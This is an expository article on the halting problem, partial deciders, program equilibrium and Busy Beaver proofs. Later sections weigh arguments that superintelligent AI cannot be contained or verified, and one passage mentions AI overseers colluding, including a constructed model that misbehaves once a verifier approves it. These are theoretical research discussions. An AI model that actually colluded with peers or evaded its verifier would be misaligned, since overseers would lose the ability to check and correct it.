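# The Halting Problem and Bounded Proof Search in Programs That Predict Other Programs

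## Programs that read other programs

The halting problem is the task of determining whether a computer program will eventually finish or run forever, given its text and its input. No program can do this correctly in every case. The result goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 work, though the name "halting problem" only came into use in the 1950s. People still write programs that predict other programs. Some tools, for instance, can prove that certain parts of an operating system always finish their work. This is possible because the tools don't have to give an answer in the hard cases.

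Since the 1980s, a small branch of game theory has studied programs that may try to predict each other. Two people each write a program, each program receives the other's text, and each then makes a move in a game whose payoffs depend on both moves. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the field open-source game theory. They have in mind both software agents and human institutions, such as companies that can read each other's bylaws. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, focus mainly on collusion, where AI systems that ought to check on one another cooperate instead.

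### Text, input and halting

A program is text stored in a file, so other programs can read it. A program that counts the characters in a file can count those in another program, or in itself. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) traces this idea to John von Neumann, who described a computer program as both a set of instructions and a file for programs to read and compare. The University of Strathclyde's *CS208 Logic & Algorithms* makes no distinction between programs and data, because the proof about the halting problem needs a program that can take itself as input.

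A program can get a copy of its own text from whoever runs it, or it can contain instructions that reproduce that text, a technique programmers call a quine. Oesterheld (2022) points out in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that the results are the same either way.

A program halts if it finishes running after finitely many steps. The one-line program `while true: continue` obviously never halts, but other programs are much harder to judge. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a Turing machine (the standard minimal model of a computer, with a finite table of states and a tape of symbols) that tests whether each even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, and halts at the first one that is not. The machine has only 25 states, yet it halts exactly if Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is false,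 so determining whether it halts would settle the conjecture.

Running a program can show that it halts, but not that it runs forever, because a program still running after a billion steps may stop at the next one.

Turing proved that no complete decider exists for halting. A complete decider is a program that always halts, always answers yes or no, and is always right. For any single program, either "always answer yes" or "always answer no" correctly answers whether it halts, but no single procedure is right for every program. Complete deciders do exist for many other questions, such as whether a text contains the letter q or whether a program halts within its first thousand steps.

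A partial decider also always halts, but it may answer "unknown" as well as yes or no. Any yes or no it gives is correct. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) uses "decider" in this sense, for programs that read a Turing machine and output HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN. In textbooks, a decider is usually a machine that halts on every input with a definite answer. A partial decider is easy to write, since a program that always answers "unknown" meets the definition. The difficulty is in making "unknown" rare.

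### Proofs that a machine can check

We can establish facts about a program without waiting for it to finish by proving them. A formal proof, like a program, is a text. Each line is either an axiom, which the system accepts from the start, or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. The main rule of the proof system in Critch (2016), *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, is modus ponens, which derives "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". In the following toy proof about a program X, the first two lines stand in for axioms.

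1. If X's only instruction is "return D", then X returns D on every input.
2. X's only instruction is "return D".
3. X returns D on every input.

To check line 3, a machine confirms that line 1 has the form "if [line 2] then [line 3]". This requires only comparing strings of symbols, not understanding what X is. Checking a finished proof therefore always halts, but searching for one may not.

S denotes the proof system, a fixed formal system in which programs look for proofs about other programs. It is usually Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers with addition, multiplication and induction. Arithmetic can describe software because every text can be coded as a number, which turns a statement about what a program does to a text into a statement about numbers. For any function that a computer can calculate, Peano Arithmetic has a formula that relates its inputs to its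 outputs. The programs under study therefore need not be written in the same programming language, as Critch and colleagues stress. Duclaux and colleagues add only two symbols to Peano Arithmetic, one for each possible move in the game, and an axiom that makes one of them 0 and the other 1 without fixing which.

Proofs have code numbers too, so S can express facts about its own proofs. The most useful such statement here is □_k φ, which abbreviates "φ has a proof in S of at most k symbols". Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, distinguishes a mathematician's assertion, made from outside the system, that a proof of φ exists from the sentence inside the system that expresses this. That sentence can itself appear as a line in a proof.

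S is sound if it proves only true statements. Similarly, a decider is sound if all its yes and no answers are true. Work on proof-searching programs assumes that S is sound, so if a search finds a proof that a program cooperates, the program does cooperate. Soundness does not determine whether φ is true when a search for a proof of φ fails. φ may be false, or it may be true but have no proof in S, or only proofs longer than the search allowed.

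Proof length is measured in symbols rather than lines because, as Critch points out, a three-line proof is not short if its first line would not fit on any physical computer. Length also depends on notation. Traditional Peano Arithmetic writes five as five copies of a "successor" symbol followed by a zero, so a million takes over a million symbols. Critch uses binary to avoid this. Critch and colleagues observe that ten characters are too few to prove formally that a program consisting of "return D" returns D, while a billion (about 200,000 pages) should be enough in any reasonable proof language. For any limit k, only finitely many texts have k symbols or fewer, so a program can check each one and then stop.

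### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Police hold two accomplices in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can only get token sentences on a firearms charge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the story comes from Albert Tucker, and the game behind it is usually attributed to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who ran an experiment with it in 1950.

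Staying silent is "cooperating" and confessing is "defecting", or C and D for short. With the payoffs that Critch uses, where higher is better and the row player's number comes first, the game looks like this:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is better by one point in both cases, so it dominates cooperation, and the same holds for Column. But each player's defection also lowers the other player's score by 2. If both players follow this argument, they get 1 each, when they could have got 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of moves from which neither player can gain by changing their own move alone.

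The game is one-shot, meaning the players meet once and cannot reward or punish each other in a later round. The numbers in the table must already include everything the players care about, such as any damage to Row's reputation from defecting.

In the dominance argument, Column's move stays fixed while Row compares payoffs of 2 and 3, or 0 and 1. This is reasonable for two suspects who cannot see or hear each other.

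### Submitting a program instead of a move

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing C or D directly. Each program receives the other's text as input and returns C or D, and the players get the payoffs in the table. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to the 1980s, when the economist Ken Binmore imagined machines that exchange their code numbers before play, though he still thought cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was irrational.

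The two simplest entries make no use of what they receive:

```
def CooperateBot(opponent_text):
    # ignore opponent_text
    return C
```

```
def DefectBot(opponent_text):
    # ignore opponent_text
    return D
```

When they meet, CooperateBot gets 0 and DefectBot gets 3.

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs, so neither player gains by submitting a different one. Two DefectBots form a program equilibrium because DefectBot always defects, and no program can earn more than 1 against it. Two CooperateBots do not, since either player could switch to DefectBot and earn 3 instead of 2. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if the players choose definite moves in a Nash equilibrium of the original game, the programs that always make those moves form a program equilibrium.

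Tennenholtz considers a program that reads its opponent's text, cooperates if that text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate and earn 2 each. If one player submits a different program instead, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1. So mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when players choose programs, though not when they choose moves. The payoff table is the same, but the dominance argument no longer applies because it holds the opponent's move fixed, and a player who changes programs may change the other program's move.

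All this assumes that the programs halt. Tennenholtz ensures this by using a language without loops, so every program halts. Duclaux and colleagues admit only a set of programs in which every member halts when it runs on any other. Oesterheld also allows a failure to halt to be counted as a default move, such as defection. This works as a definition but not as a rule for a real tournament with unrestricted programs, because the referee would have to solve the halting problem to recognise which programs will never halt.

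### Predicting a program that predicts

Comparing texts is a crude test, because adding a comment to one of the two copies makes both defect. A less brittle program would respond to what its opponent does, however it is written, and so would need to predict its behaviour. The halting problem seems to prevent this. *Scooping the Loop Snooper* (Pullum, 2000), a proof in verse of Turing's result, opens with the line "No program can say what another will do." The game adds another difficulty, since the behaviour to be predicted may depend on the prediction. If each program predicts by running the other, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever returns a move.

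People have written programs that predict other programs by reading them. One of them, DUPOC(k), short for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation", searches every proof of at most k symbols and cooperates only if it finds one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. Oesterheld notes that without the limit this would not be a computer program in the usual sense, because no program can determine in general whether a statement has a proof. The limit ensures that the search always finishes. Turing's result applies to a predictor that is right about every program, and DUPOC(k) is not one, because it simply defects when it finds no proof. Duclaux and colleagues have worked out what several of these programs do against each other and checked the proofs by computer.

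Working out what such programs return is harder than their short code suggests. *AI cooperation in practice*, an early post on the forum LessWrong, reduces the problem to a single program, A, with no opponent. A generates and checks every proof up to some enormous size. It returns 1 if it finds a proof that A returns 1, and 0 if the search ends without one. A certainly halts, so it must return either 1 or 0. But it can return 1 only after finding a proof that it will, and it isn't obvious from the code whether such a proof exists.

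## Why no program can decide halting for every program

Program A halts because its search has a limit. For a program with no obvious limit, a tool would be useful if it could determine from the program's text whether the program ever stops. Suppose someone offers such a tool, h, which takes the text of a program p and an input x and always returns either "halts" or "runs forever". However h works, anyone who has it can write a program for which its answer is wrong.

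### A program that does the opposite

```
def D_h(p):
    if h(p, p) == "halts":
        while true: continue
    else:
        return
```

D_h takes a program text p and runs h to find out whether p halts when given its own text as input. D_h then loops forever if h outputs that p halts, and halts otherwise. The name has the subscript h because the text of D_h includes a full copy of h.

Let d be the text of D_h, and run D_h on d. The first line computes h(d, d), which is h's answer to whether this run will halt. There are two cases.

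1. h answers "halts". D_h then enters the loop and never leaves it, so it runs forever and h was wrong.
2. h answers "runs forever". D_h then returns at once, so it halts and h was wrong.

So h is not a complete decider. The argument used nothing about how h works, so it applies to every candidate.

Textbooks usually present this as a proof by contradiction. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives a version that assumes a correct procedure exists and builds from it a program that halts if and only if it does not halt. For any h that somebody has actually written, D_h is an ordinary program, though the proof by contradiction can make it seem impossible. For example, suppose a crude h answers "runs forever" if a program's text contains the word `while`, and "halts" otherwise. The text of D_h contains `while`, so h answers "runs forever",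 and D_h returns without reaching its loop.

We could add a line to h that gives the right answer for d, but the resulting program, h2, would fail on D_h2. D_h2 contains h2 in place of h, so its text differs from d and the new line does not cover it. A longer list of exceptions does not help either. Adding any comment to D_h produces a new text, d′, that behaves the same way. When run on d′, it computes h(d′, d′) and does the opposite. There are infinitely many possible comments, so h is wrong about infinitely many programs.

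A tool can avoid a wrong answer here only by giving neither answer. If h never finishes on (d, d), D_h never gets past its first line, so it also runs forever. Such an h is not wrong about D_h, but it does not always answer.

### What Turing proved in 1936

Turing's paper contains neither this argument nor the word "halt". As Hamkins and Nenu explain, Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the binary digits of a number. He called a machine circle-free if it prints infinitely many digits, and proved that no machine can determine which machines are circle-free. If one could, a second machine could use it to list all the circle-free machines and print, as its own nth digit, the opposite of the nth machine's nth digit. The second machine would be circle-free, so it would be on the list, but its digits would have to differ from those of every machine on the list, including itself.

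Turing derived from this that no machine can decide whether a given machine will ever print the symbol 0. This "printing problem" is very close to the halting problem. We can rewrite any program so that it prints a special symbol just before it stops, or so that it stops as soon as it prints one, so a decider for either problem would give a decider for the other. Stephen Kleene presented the now familiar self-referential argument in a 1952 textbook, writing about machines that "eventually stop", and Martin Davis used the phrase "halting problem" in a 1958 book. Hamkins and Nenu think it fair to credit Turing with having "essentially proved" the theorem.

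### What running a program can settle

Half of the problem is easy, because if a program halts, running it long enough will show that it does. Logicians call such a problem semi-decidable, meaning that some program confirms every yes answer but may run forever when the answer is no.

When a program halts, its run leaves a finite record of steps that a proof can check line by line, so Peano Arithmetic proves that the program halts. A run that never halts leaves no such record, though some endless runs are still easy to spot. If a machine's entire state, including its memory, ever repeats exactly, the machine will loop forever. Hamkins and Nenu attribute the difficulty to programs that never halt and never repeat, such as a search for a larger pair of twin primes when no larger pair exists.

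No procedure can confirm every case of running forever. If one existed, we could run it alongside p, alternating steps. One of the two would eventually finish, and whichever did would show whether p halts, so we could decide halting for every program. Searching through all the proofs in the proof system S is also a procedure, so if S is sound, some programs run forever but S contains no proof that they do.

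In many other cases, a proof can settle whether a program halts when running it cannot. Blanchard and colleagues mention a Turing machine with 744 states that halts exactly if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is false. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The machine therefore runs forever.

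### From halting to cooperation

In a program game, a player wants to know whether the opponent will cooperate. Knowing whether it halts is only part of that. But the impossibility carries over. Take any program q, with its input already written into it, and build this entry:

```
def RunThenCooperate_q(opponent_text):
    run q
    return C
```

If q halts, the entry reaches its last line and cooperates with every opponent. If q runs forever, the entry never returns a move, so it does not cooperate.

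Now suppose c is a complete decider for cooperation. It takes the texts of two programs and always answers correctly whether the first cooperates with the second. To find out whether q halts, we could write out the text of RunThenCooperate_q and give it to c together with, say, the text of DefectBot. Neither step involves running q. We would then know from c's answer whether q halts. This method would work for every q, but no program can decide halting for every program, so c cannot exist.

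Cooperation is only one example. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that no complete decider exists for any property of what programs compute if some programs have the property and some lack it. The proof starts with a program that runs forever on every input. Suppose this program lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument applies to the opposite property.) Let b be any program that has the property. Then, for any program q, the program "run q, then do what b does" has the property exactly when q halts, so a decider for the property would decide halting.

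Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend on a program's outputs, not on how it is written or how fast it runs. So it does not apply to whether a program's source code contains the letter q, or to whether the program halts within its first thousand steps, since a fast program and a slow one can compute the same thing.

A tournament organiser might object that RunThenCooperate_q is not a fair entry when q runs forever, since it never makes a move. The problem does not go away if the rules admit only programs that halt. Let c be any predictor that always answers, and consider this program, where `my_text` is its own text:

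```
def Contrary_c(opponent_text):
    if c(my_text, opponent_text) == "cooperates":
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

Because c always answers, Contrary_c always makes a move, and c is always wrong about which one.

### What the theorem does not rule out

Every candidate decider gets some program wrong, but there is no single program that they all get wrong. The decider h is wrong about what D_h does with its own text, d, but a few lines of code can predict this correctly by running h on (d, d) and reversing the answer.

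*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) overlooks this distinction when it concludes that computers are "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them". A program that recognises the line `return D` can predict DefectBot's output without executing it.

However, a particular proof system may be unable to prove whether a single program halts. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for set theory, and halts if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZF cannot prove this. A system that adds the consistency of ZF as an axiom proves it easily. So even here, the difficulty depends on both the program and the method used to analyze it.

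The theorem also doesn't apply to a restricted class of programs unless the class contains a program like D_h. In Tennenholtz's language without loops, every program halts, so a program that always answers "yes" is a complete decider. Any finite class also has a complete decider, a table of correct answers, though somebody has to find the answers. Blanchard and colleagues found them for the almost 17 trillion Turing machines with five states and two symbols that start on a blank tape. Removing redundant cases left 181,385,789 machines, and the collaboration settled all of them with proofs that the software Coq checked. General methods dealt with all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 runs for more than 5 × 10^51 steps before it falls into a repeating pattern.

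As a result, we know that any such five-state machine still running after 47,176,870 steps will never stop. The work on six-state machines is unfinished. On October 30, 2026, the same collaboration's bbchallenge wiki listed 608 undecided machines, counting equivalent ones once.

If we know that a program will halt, an even simpler remedy is to run it and see what it does. This may take a long time, but the answer is certain to be right. This is consistent with Contrary_c, which defeats any predictor c that always gives an answer, because a c that predicts by running programs does not always give one. Contrary_c starts this c, which runs Contrary_c, which starts c again, and so on without end, so c never answers and Contrary_c never halts.

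Two players can get into the same trouble without either of them trying to be contrary. Consider a program that runs its opponent and returns the same move:

```
def CopyMove(opponent_text):
    return run(opponent_text, my_text)
```

CopyMove returns C against CooperateBot and D against DefectBot. It never returns against another copy of itself, because each copy waits for the other. The remedy required us to know beforehand that the program would halt, but whether CopyMove halts depends on its input, which is a program that may be waiting for CopyMove.

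When two copies of a program that returns its opponent's move play each other, both cooperating and both defecting would fit the code, but running the programs produces neither outcome. If we replace one copy with a program that returns the opposite of its opponent's move, no pair of moves fits, because one program requires the moves to match and the other requires them to differ. No method of prediction could let both programs predict correctly and still follow their rules.

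### The argument that nobody can verify an AI system

Some researchers have concluded from these theorems that advanced AI cannot be guaranteed to behave safely. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) make this argument about superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted people. They model it as a program that takes the state of the world as input and acts on the world. To contain the superintelligence, a control program must block it whenever it would harm people and let it run otherwise, which requires deciding whether it would cause harm.

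The proof follows the pattern of RunThenCooperate_q. Given any program T and input I, Alfonseca and colleagues write a program that runs T on I and then carries out a specified harmful procedure. This program harms people if and only if T halts on I. A program that could decide, for all programs and inputs, whether they cause harm could therefore also decide halting, so no such program exists.

The impossibility result is correct, but it concerns all programs, and a developer has to check only the one that is about to run. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore assume that a superintelligence can simulate every Turing machine on every input and is written in a language with an operation that harms humans. This assumption strengthens their argument, because halting can be undecidable even for a single program when its input varies. Davis posed the halting problem in that form in 1958, for one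 fixed machine at a time. A universal machine runs whatever program its input describes, and it halts exactly when that program does. So no decider can be right about the universal machine on every input.

The ability to run any program does not by itself make harm undecidable. In the construction of Alfonseca and colleagues, T can't hurt anyone because it runs in isolation from the outside world, and the harm comes from the step after it. An interpreter that can run every program but can't reach a harmful step is harmless on every input, and this is easy to prove. The argument applies only to a system whose input can make it finish an arbitrary computation and then do damage.

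Designers may be able to avoid building such a system. Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge point out in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that an AI could be engineered not to execute arbitrary subroutines. They observe that a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing which ones to carry out. They add that although no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem.

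The definition of containment is also very demanding, because it requires the control program to block every harmful system and admit every harmless one. A program that admits only systems with a checked proof of harmlessness will never admit a harmful one, provided the proof system is sound and the proof describes the world correctly. It fails the definition only because it blocks some harmless systems. Alfonseca and colleagues write that deciding harm must involve some positive rate of error, but the theorem allows all the errors to be refusals of harmless systems.

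They would probably reply that the gate would reject every program worth having. They hold that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs, such as those used in train scheduling, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty cannot be restricted in this way. That may be true, but it is a prediction about engineering and does not follow from Turing's or Rice's theorem. They support it by noting that about 40 five-state Turing machines were still unresolved in 2021, and that AI programs are far larger. The five-state machines have since been settled. Size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to prove whether a program halts. A program with a million instructions and no loops is easy to prove halting, while hundreds of six-state machines are still undecided.

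Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, go further and conclude that misalignment, the failure of an AI system to act in line with human values, is inevitable. Undecidability cannot establish this, because some things can have a property even when there is no general test for it. DefectBot halts, for example, although no program can decide halting for every program. Their experiments consist of ten ethical debates between language models, with some models instructed to argue subversive positions. The results concern how easily models change their stated opinions and don't address whether a proof of aligned behaviour can exist.

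### Building only what can be proved

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, prove the impossibility again, using an AI model that runs the proposed verifier on its own code and misbehaves if the verifier approves it. They then argue that because the theorem is about arbitrary models, a developer can avoid the problem by starting with a finite set of components that have a desired property and joining them only by operations that preserve it. This method can produce infinitely many systems that all have the property.

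One example is a simple neural network, which always halts because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other basic operations. Suppose a judge program also always halts, and accepts or rejects the network's output for each input. If the inputs are L bits long, a program can test the network on all 2^L of them. For L = 300, that number has 91 digits, so the test is possible in principle but not in practice.

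Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge on each output the network produces. If the judge rejects an output, the system instead returns a prepared one that the judge accepts. The system's final output then passes the judge on every input, whatever happens inside the network. This requires extra running time and, when the judge rejects often, many prepared outputs.

Loops can remove the guarantee of halting. An AI agent may call a language model repeatedly until the model produces a stop signal, which may never come. A counter that ends the loop after a fixed number of steps restores the guarantee. Melo and colleagues also propose a reward that shrinks with time until stopping is the better option. This is weaker than a counter because it works only if the system maximises that reward.

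They claim that once a system is guaranteed to halt, its other properties become decidable too, including alignment. This is true of the network with L-bit inputs, but not of programs whose inputs can have any length. For any program q, consider:

```
def Watch_q(n):
    run q for at most n steps
    if q has halted: return D
    return C
```

Watch_q halts for every number n. It returns C for every n if and only if q runs forever, so no program can decide, for all q, whether Watch_q always returns C. If a program is guaranteed to halt, we can learn what it does on any one input by running it. To cover all inputs, we also need a limit on the inputs, a proof about the particular program, or a filter that checks each output as it appears.

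Melo and colleagues say that halting alone does not make a system aligned. They also assume that the judge already exists, though they consider writing it the main practical difficulty. If the judge accepts harmful outputs, the guarantee covers those outputs too. Their article restates known theorems and offers no empirical results, so it leaves open whether a highly capable system can be built this way.

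The two sides' mathematical claims are compatible because they use different quantifiers. Alfonseca and colleagues show that every checker misjudges some system. Melo and colleagues need only some systems whose good behaviour somebody can prove. The impossibility result would rule out the designers' approach only if nobody could prove the good behaviour of any system capable enough to be worth building, and neither Turing's theorem nor Rice's implies that. The designers therefore have the better argument on the narrow question of whether undecidability makes verified AI impossible.

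Their reply works because a developer can choose what to build and refuse to run anything that lacks a proof. But a player in a program game chooses only one of the two programs. The opponent may submit anything the rules allow, including a program that contains a copy of the player's predictor and does the opposite of what the copy predicts.

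## Deciders that may answer "unknown"

No predictor can handle every such opponent, but it can choose how to fail. We would like a halting decider to have three properties: it always stops, it always answers yes or no, and it is never wrong. By Turing's theorem no program has all three. A program can have two of them, and this short one has the first and the third:

```
def h(p, x):
    run p on x for at most 1000 steps
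    if p halted: return "halts"
    if p repeated an earlier configuration: return "runs forever"
    return "unknown"
```

A configuration is the program's entire state, including its memory. A program that repeats a configuration will loop forever, so both definite answers are always right, and h is a partial decider. *Busy Beaver Backwards* (2025), a blog post about such deciders, writes the three answers as `Some(true)`, `Some(false)` and `None`.

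If we remove the limit of 1,000 steps, we get a simulator that is never wrong and never answers "unknown", but runs forever on any program that neither halts nor repeats itself. If we instead keep the limit and change the last line to `return "runs forever"`, we get a guesser that always stops with a yes or a no, but is wrong about every program that takes more than 1,000 steps to halt.

People use all three methods. Someone who waits for a script to finish is relying on a simulator, and someone who kills it after an hour, assuming it is stuck, is guessing. A search through every proof up to a fixed length is a partial decider, since it can answer "unknown" when it finds nothing.

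### D_h against a partial decider

The program D_h runs h on D_h's own text, d. It loops forever if h returns "halts", and otherwise it returns. If h is a partial decider, it can't return "halts", because D_h would then loop. It can't return "runs forever" either, because D_h would then return. So h must return "unknown". D_h then takes its `else` branch and returns, which proves that D_h halts even though h cannot return "halts" for it.

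The h above runs D_h for 1,000 steps, but D_h begins by running its own copy of h, which has to simulate another D_h for 1,000 steps. Simulating 1,000 steps takes more than 1,000 steps, so D_h is still on its first line when h reaches its limit. Raising the limit to a million doesn't help, because the copy inside the new D_h has the higher limit too.

If we patch h with the right answer for (d, d), we get a decider h2 that is still never wrong. But h2 has to answer "unknown" about D_h2, which also halts.

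No finite number of patches can make a partial decider complete, because every partial decider answers "unknown" in infinitely many cases. If there were only finitely many, a table could store the right answers, and the decider and table together would be a complete decider. This argument holds even if nobody knows how to fill in the table, because Turing's theorem rules out the existence of a complete decider.

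If only finitely many of the "unknown" programs halted, we could list those in a table and read every other "unknown" as "runs forever". That would give a complete decider, which is impossible, so infinitely many of the "unknown" programs halt. The same argument with "halts" and "runs forever" swapped shows that infinitely many of them run forever. Anyone who always reads "unknown" as "halts", or always as "runs forever", will therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs.

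### Settling the five-state machines

In the Busy Beaver problem, S(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take on a blank tape before it halts. (This S is unrelated to the proof system S.) No program can compute S(n) for every n, because such a program would let us decide whether any of these machines halts on a blank tape by running it for S(n) steps.

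In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. To prove that this is the record, somebody had to show that every other five-state machine either halts within that many steps or runs forever. Allen Brady, who had proved the value of S(4), the record for four-state machines, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state record. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* gave the proof in 2024.

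A Turing machine has a head that reads one cell of the tape at a time, and a table with one entry for each combination of state and symbol. Each entry gives a symbol to write, a direction to move and a state to enter. If the machine reaches an empty entry, it halts. The enumeration by Blanchard and colleagues starts from an empty table and fills in an entry only when a running machine reaches it. One machine's first instruction moves the head right and keeps the same state. On a blank tape, the machine never uses its other nine entries, so it stands for about 794 billion complete tables. Grouping tables this way reduced the 17 trillion machines to 181,385,789.

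Each of these machines went through a pipeline of deciders. If one decider answered UNKNOWN, the next one tried. Here is a simplified version, with the number of machines that each stage settled:

| Stage | Method | Run forever | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops | Look for a repeating pattern of steps | 126,994,099 | 48,379,711 |
| n-gram Closed Position Set | Track only the cells near the head | 6,005,142 | 0 |
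| Repeated Word List | Treat a block that repeats often enough as repeating any number of times | 6,577 | 0 |
| Finite automata | Check a ready-made description of the tapes the machine can produce | 40 | 0 |
| Long runs | Run the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps | 0 | 183 |
| Individual proofs | Analyse each machine separately | 13 | 0 |
| Reduction | Show that the machine behaves like one already settled | 24 | 0 |
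| Total | | 133,005,895 | 48,379,894 |

The loop decider, the easiest test, settled 96.7% of the machines with a limit of 130 steps. It recognises exact repeats and machines that repeat the same moves while drifting along the tape. The drifting kind made up about 86% of the loops it found.

### How one decider works

The second decider can prove that a machine runs forever even if its configuration never repeats. Take this three-state machine, made up for illustration:

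| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move left, enter B | write 1, move right, stay in A |
| B | write 1, move right, enter C | write 1, move left, stay in B |
| C | (empty, so halt) | write 1, move right, enter A |

On a blank tape, the machine builds a block of 1s. In state A it crosses the block to the right, adds a 1 at the right end and turns round. In state B it crosses back, adds a 1 at the left end and turns round, passing through C. Each crossing takes longer than the last because the block keeps growing, so the loop decider finds no loop. The machine can halt only if it reads a 0 in state C.

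The n-gram decider builds a list of "views", each of which records the state, the symbol under the head and the n nearest symbols on either side, and ignores the rest of the tape. If n is 1, the first view is 0[A0]0, which means that the machine is in state A, reading a 0 with a 0 on each side. The machine then writes 1, moves left and enters B. The head is now on the old left neighbour, a 0, and the new 1 is on its right. The cell on its left was outside the previous view, so the decider adds both possibilities, 0[B0]1 and 1[B0]1. (The real decider tries only strings that it has already seen on that side, which can keep the list shorter.) It follows every new view in the same way until the list stops growing.

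For this machine, the list stops at eleven views:

- State A: 0[A0]0, 1[A0]0, 1[A0]1, 1[A1]0, 1[A1]1
- State B: 0[B0]1, 1[B0]1, 0[B1]1, 1[B1]1
- State C: 1[C1]0, 1[C1]1

Any view that can follow one of these eleven is already on the list. The machine's starting view is also on the list, so the machine never leaves it. State C does not read a 0 in any of the eleven views, so the machine never halts. The decider reaches this conclusion after a finite amount of work, even though the tape keeps filling forever.

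Two of the views, 1[A0]1 and 1[B0]1, never occur in a real run, because the machine never leaves a 0 between two 1s. They don't affect the answer here. With another machine, an impossible view might lead to an empty entry, and the decider would then answer UNKNOWN even if the machine runs forever. Ignoring the rest of the tape can therefore prevent the decider from settling a machine, but it can't produce a wrong answer. A larger n rules out more impossible views and makes the list longer. The collaboration also had each cell record the last few states and symbols with which the machine had visited it, which settled another 887,093 machines.

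### Trusting the deciders

A bug in a partial decider can make its definite answers wrong. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev published a program that left only 43 five-state machines unsettled, but others found its roughly 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal difficult to verify. The 2024 proof avoids this problem. Its contributors proved in Coq that each decider is correct, then ran the deciders inside Coq. Anyone who trusts Coq needs to read only a 121-line file containing the theorem and its definitions.

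Finding an argument can also be separate from checking it. For the 40 machines in the finite automata stage, contributors found the descriptions beforehand, and the Coq proof only checks that they work. The 13 individual proofs took more effort, and the one for a machine nicknamed Skelet #17 is almost 7,000 lines long.

AI systems can now do much of this kind of proof writing. Stérin (2026), in *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 proved 258 of the 260 lemmas in the corresponding four-state proof. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate the five-state proof into Lean in July 2026. The first version left out two machines, whose proofs followed within two weeks.

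### Six-state machines that lead to open problems

For some six-state machines, we know exactly what they do and still can't say whether they halt. One, Antihydra, came to light in June 2024. At regular points in its run, its tape holds a block of a ones, then a 0, then a block of b ones. The numbers start at a = 0 and b = 4, and then change by these rules:

- If b is even, a goes up by 2 and b becomes 3b/2 + 2.
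- If b is odd and a is at least 1, a goes down by 1 and b becomes 3(b + 1)/2.
- If b is odd and a is 0, the machine halts.

The pair (a, b) therefore runs through (0, 4), (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23) and (5, 36). Antihydra halts only if odd values of b come up often enough to use up all of a. If b were odd or even at random, a would tend to rise, and each extra unit of a would multiply the chance of ever halting by about 0.618. Simulations have taken a past a billion, and Blanchard and colleagues put the chance of halting at about 4.84 × 10^−224394395. This estimate doesn't prove that Antihydra never halts, because b follows a fixed rule and is not random. Blanchard and colleagues warn that a bad probabilistic model can give a 100% chance of halting to a machine that provably never halts.

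Busy Beaver researchers call such machines Cryptids. Antihydra's rules resemble those of the Collatz conjecture, a famously hard problem. It says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if we repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. In 1972 John Conway proved that no program can answer this kind of question for all rules of a similar form. His result doesn't make Antihydra undecidable, because Antihydra is a single machine on a blank tape.

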